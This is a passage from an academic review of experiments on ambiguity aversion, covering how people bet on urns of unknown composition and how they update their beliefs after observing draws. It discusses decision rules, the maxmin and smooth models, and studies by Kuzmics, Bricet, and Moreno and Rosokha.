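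The conclusion follows only if subjects believed that all three balls came from the same unchanged box and judged each rule by its chance of winning at each composition. The paper's second argument, from preferences over sequences of colours, covers the 17 subjects who took the known bet after both mixed samples. As explained earlier, this argument needs a stronger condition on the order of draws than the one stated in the paper.

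The test also compares the share of dominated choices with zero, so any model would fail it if subjects made occasional mistakes. Someone choosing at random among the 81 rules would pick a dominated one 41 per cent of the time. Nearly half the subjects picked the same rule, so the choices were not random, but a subject who understood the problem might not have cared about five cents. Epstein and Halevy's subjects had to give up a dollar to show a strict preference, whereas subjects in this experiment did not. The result is therefore strong evidence that people do not always choose the best rule, and weaker evidence that they would stick to a dominated rule if it cost them something.

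To address the worry about confusion, the authors asked subjects afterwards, without payment, which bet they would have chosen if there had been no draws to observe. Fifteen of the 17 subjects who took the known bet after both mixed samples answered white, compared with two of the nine whose rules fit expected utility. The authors infer that the same motive lies behind the choice without draws and the choice after a mixed sample. They also infer that because monotone models can't explain the choice after a mixed sample, these models are probably not the best explanation of Ellsberg's original finding either.

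The first inference is plausible, although people may have answered the later question to seem consistent. The second does not follow as easily, because a person can be averse to ambiguity exactly as maxmin describes and still choose a dominated rule if she applies maxmin to each sample separately.

### Why take the known bet after a mixed sample?

Suppose a subject treats the four questions as separate problems, uses the imprecise beta model, and updates every prior after each sample. After two greens, a bet on green is worth 2/(2 + s) to her, and after a mixed sample, a bet on either colour is worth 1/(2 + s). She therefore chooses GKKY for any prior strength s between about 0.04 and 2.08, a range that includes the values statisticians usually recommend. This explains the most popular rule without special assumptions. A maxmin subject who never updated her set of priors would have chosen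 KKKK, which only three people did.

Kuzmics and colleagues point out that their subjects chose only once, so nobody could abandon a plan. But a subject who answers in advance can still consider one sample at a time, and putting four separate questions on the screen encourages this.

In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) studied whether subjects hedge across questions when only one, chosen at random, counts for payment. About half made an Ellsberg-type choice without randomization, compared with 25 to 29 per cent when randomization offered a hedge. This suggests that roughly half of the ambiguity-averse subjects considered the questions together, while the rest considered each one separately.

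Doubts about whether the draws are alike explain much less. A maxmin bettor who thinks each draw may have its own chance of green between 0.3 and 0.7 does best with KKKK. Yet 21 of the 27 subjects bet on green after two greens and on yellow after two yellows. They evidently thought they could learn something about the next ball from the ones they had observed.

A subject may also fail to notice that the order of a mixed sample can serve as a coin, because a bet after either order looks like a plain guess on its own. The coin experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, part of the same preregistered design, shows that people easily miss a hedge. Among subjects who could choose the coin but saw no video, only 14 of 54 took it and 20 took the known bet. Among those who saw only the video about the coin before the toss, 32 of 48 took the coin and 14 took the known bet.

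So many people do not see the value of a hedge even when it is on the list, and a short explanation helps most of them. Whether the argument itself persuaded them is less clear, because the opposing video, about the coin after the toss, also raised the coin's share, to 18 of 44. Part of the effect may come from drawing attention to the option.

In the decision-rule experiment, nobody explained the hedge to subjects, who had to build it by combining two separate answers. Someone who considers one sample at a time will miss the hedge for that reason alone, so these two explanations overlap.

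The remaining explanation is that subjects simply prefer known chances. Suppose a subject has a uniform prior but subtracts a fixed amount from her chance of winning whenever she bets on the unknown urn. She thinks green has a chance of 0.75 after two greens and 0.5 after a mixed sample, so she chooses GKKY if the amount is between 1 and 26 percentage points. This rule fits the data as well as maxmin applied to each sample separately.

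An experiment by Jabarian and Lazarus (2023) is evidence for such a taste, because its subjects had no sample to consider. Each subject chose between a half-and-half urn and an urn of unknown composition, and won if two balls drawn from it with replacement had the same colour. The unknown urn gives at least an even chance of winning whatever its composition, for the same reason that copying does. Yet 55 per cent chose the half-and-half urn. Some subjects also received problems designed to show why the unknown urn is better. They seemed to grasp the point but did not apply it to the original choice. Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake, not because it may lead to a worse outcome.

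Kuzmics and colleagues also review an experiment that Yang and Yao published in 2017. Each subject chose an urn and received one prize if the first ball was white and another if the second was red. The expected number of prizes is one for either urn, and the unknown urn carries less risk unless it is evenly split. Between 27 and 52 per cent of subjects, depending on the treatment, made choices that neither expected utility nor the monotone models allow. Subjects did not need to update their beliefs here either, so evaluating samples separately cannot fully explain these choices.

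Subjects who seem to prefer known chances may instead be reluctant to bet against someone who knows more. In the decision-rule experiment, the experimenters had filled Box B and announced that they would not reveal its contents. In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Chen removed this difference in knowledge but kept the ambiguity, and subjects then preferred the ambiguous bet. Suspecting the experimenters would have been unreasonable in St. Louis, because the box was already full and each subject chose her own colours, but people may follow a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

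None of these explanations accounts for every choice. Separate evaluation, together with some aversion to ambiguity or a preference for known chances, best fits the most popular rule. The later experiments suggest that many people would keep this preference even if they considered the whole problem.

### How to tell the explanations apart

An experimenter could offer complete rules as single options, such as "bet on the colour of the first ball, whatever it is", and carry out the rule each subject chooses. If subjects had taken the known bet because they were thinking about one sample at a time, many should switch to this copying rule. If they switched only after someone explained that copying wins at least half the time, their difficulty would be in seeing that copying is a hedge. People who doubt that the draws are alike, or who prefer known chances, should stay with the known bet with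 or without the explanation.

Lowering the known chance from 0.49 to 0.40 would measure the taste. A subject who subtracts less than 10 percentage points from ambiguous bets would then bet on a colour after a mixed sample. A maxmin subject with s = 2 who considers samples separately would not, because she would still value a bet on either colour at only 0.25. The change would also raise the largest possible cost of GKKY, relative to GGYY, from five cents to 50 cents.

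To test for doubts about the draws, the monitor could draw three balls out of sight, replacing each one after noting its colour, and let a lottery decide which two colours to reveal. The lottery makes the order irrelevant by design, so using it should matter only to subjects who suspected that the draws differed. To test for suspicion of the experimenter, the monitor could have a blindfolded subject fill the box from a large mixed supply, so that nobody knew what it held.

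Longer samples would also help. After five greens and five yellows, or fifty of each, the best guess is still that the next ball has an even chance of being either color, but the bettor knows far more about the urn. If she takes the known bet after a mixed sample because of ambiguity, that bet should appeal to her less as the sample grows.

### Attitudes as the sample grows

Abdellaoui, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning under ambiguity*, varied the number of draws that subjects saw before betting on an urn with an unknown share of winning chips. For each bet they asked for a matching probability, the known chance of winning that the subject considers just as good. They also asked separately what the subject believed about the urn after seeing the draws. Suppose she thinks the chance of winning is 0.60 but considers a known chance of 0.55 just as good as the bet. The gap of 0.05 reflects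 her attitude to ambiguity. If Bayes' rule would have given 0.57, the gap of 0.03 between that and her belief of 0.60 reflects how she learned from the draws.

In experiments, learning moved people towards ambiguity neutrality. With small samples, these changes in attitude affected choices about as much as departures from Bayes' rule did. An experimenter who ignored attitudes to ambiguity would therefore misread a good part of what people do after a few draws.

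The smooth model predicts some shift towards neutrality even if φ never changes, because more draws narrow the range of likely compositions. With a square-root φ and a uniform prior, a bet on green is worth 0.444 before any draw, 0.490 after five greens in ten draws, and 0.499 after fifty in a hundred. But Abdellaoui and colleagues found the shift in an analysis based on the smooth model as well as in the raw choices, which suggests that attitudes themselves may depend on how much a person has seen.

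Bricet (2018), in *Precise versus imprecise datasets*, compared samples of different lengths. Ninety-one subjects in Paris made 20 choices between two bags of 200 balls, each ball blue or red. They saw a record of 10 draws with replacement from one bag and a record of 100 draws from the other. The share of blue was nearly the same in both records and ranged from about 0.1 to 0.9 across questions. Subjects chose a bag for a bet on blue and a bag for a bet on red. One randomly selected choice counted, and subjects left with €18 if they won or €6 if they lost.

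A preference for one bag need not involve ambiguity. Someone with a uniform prior puts the chance of blue at 0.17 after seeing one blue ball in ten, and at 0.12 after seeing eleven in a hundred. She therefore prefers the short record for a bet on blue and the long record for a bet on red. No single probability measure can explain preferring the long record for both colours, because blue and red cannot both be more likely in the same bag. Bricet checked this by varying the long record by one ball in each direction, for example with 51 or 49 blue balls.

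| Pattern of answers | All questions | Records close to half blue |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with expected utility | 58% | 54% |
| Prefers the long record for both colours | 20% | 19% |
| Prefers the short record for both colours | 9% | 15% |
| Violates monotonicity | 13% | 12% |

The second and third rows include subjects who chose that record in three of the four related bets. The average score was 0.96 on a scale from −10 to 10, where 10 means choosing the long record every time. This is a small but statistically significant lean towards ambiguity aversion.

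The design probably misses some mild aversion. A bettor with a square-root φ and a uniform prior is averse enough to take the known 0.49 bet when she has seen no draws. Offered a bet on blue, she values the bag with five blue in ten draws at 0.490 and the bag with 49 blue in a hundred at 0.489. She picks the bag with the shorter record, which has a slightly higher share of blue, so Bricet would count her as neutral. A maxmin bettor with s = 2 values the two bags at 0.417 and 0.480, so the design identifies her as averse. The 58 per cent therefore shows that few people are as averse as the maxmin bettor after ten draws, but not that most people have no aversion.

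Some answers that look like a liking for ambiguity may come from hedging across questions, because a subject who bets on both colours of one bag has no reason to care which bag she uses.

Two experiments that Bricet describes also suggest that people find small samples informative. Arad and Gayer told one group the composition of an urn and showed another group eight draws from it. The two groups valued bets on the urn similarly. Ert and Trautmann let subjects sample an unknown prospect as often as they liked at no cost, and the median subject stopped after 11 to 15 draws, depending on the problem. One explanation is people's tendency to expect even a small sample to resemble its source closely, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the law of small numbers.

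### How people weigh new draws

Moreno and Rosokha (2016), in *Learning Under Compound Risk vs. Learning Under Ambiguity*, tested whether people learn differently when they don't know how an urn was filled. They recruited 113 students at Purdue University and excluded seven who seemed not to understand the task. For one group, the experimenters built four urns in full view and a participant picked one at random, so everyone could work out the chance of each composition. The other group saw an urn with two marbles of unknown colours, to which the experimenters added one black and one white. In both cases the chance of drawing black was ¼, ½ or ¾.

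Subjects chose between sure amounts from $7 to $28 and a bet that paid $33 if the next marble was black and $5 otherwise. They made these choices before any draws and again after each of four sets of three draws, all with replacement. Earlier questions about urns of known composition measured their attitude to risk. One of each subject's 56 decisions counted for payment.

The fitted model has a beta prior and two weights, one for the initial belief and one for new draws. Suppose the prior has a = b = 2 and three black marbles are drawn. Under Bayes' rule, the chance of black rises from 0.50 to 5/7, or about 0.71. A person who counts each new marble twice raises it to 8/10, or 0.80. Subjects who faced the ambiguous urn gave new draws significantly too much weight, while those who knew the chances of each composition were close to Bayes' rule. Both groups initially put the chance of black below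 one half, and their initial beliefs did not differ.

Because nobody could bet on white, a low starting value might reflect a suspicion that the urn held few black marbles. Moreno and Rosokha think this unlikely, since the group that watched the experimenters build the urns was just as pessimistic. Offering bets on only one colour also makes it hard to distinguish learning too fast from a response to falling ambiguity. An ambiguity-averse person becomes more willing to bet as ambiguity falls, even if her best guess stays the same. Abdellaoui and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about beliefs separately.

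Individuals also differ widely around the average. Bland and Rosokha (2021), in *Learning Under Uncertainty with Multiple Priors*, sorted subjects into types and found that most followed Bayes' rule with both kinds of urn. The next largest group followed it when they knew the chances of each composition but learned with a set of priors when they did not. Prior-by-prior updating and related rules may therefore describe a substantial minority well, but not the typical person.

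These studies agree that people respond to observed draws, and the urn experiments suggest that about ten draws are enough to remove much of the reluctance to bet on unknown contents. This fits the choices in St. Louis, where two balls of the same colour led most subjects to give up the known bet. If people give extra weight to new draws under ambiguity, such a short run would be even more persuasive. Caution should have the most effect after a mixed pair, because the bettor's best guess stays at one half and most of her ambiguity remains.

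Evidence from experiments without urns is less consistent. In *The effect of learning on ambiguity attitudes*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2018) studied options on the prices of newly listed shares. Subjects showed little ambiguity aversion at first, and it did not decrease as they received more information.

### Chances to learn that people pass up

In all these experiments, subjects saw the draws whichever bet they preferred. Outside the laboratory, people often learn about an uncertain option only by trying it. Stefan Trautmann and Richard Zeckhauser studied this situation in *Shunning Uncertainty* (2013), using repeated bets on the colours of chips drawn from bags. Many subjects chose a bag with known chances even though they could have learned about the unknown bag by betting on it, and so gave up expected winnings.

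The loss is easy to calculate in the urn problem. Suppose someone will bet twice on the same urn and may change colour after seeing the first ball. With a uniform prior, she wins the first bet half the time, and she wins the second two thirds of the time by betting on the colour of the first ball. She therefore averages 1.17 wins, against 0.98 from taking the known bet twice.

Even a cautious, maxmin bettor who values each win equally prefers the unknown urn if she plans both bets together. If she bets on green first and yellow second, she wins p + (1 − p) = 1 time on average, whatever the proportion p of green balls, without learning anything from the first draw. She takes the known bet twice only if she considers each bet separately.
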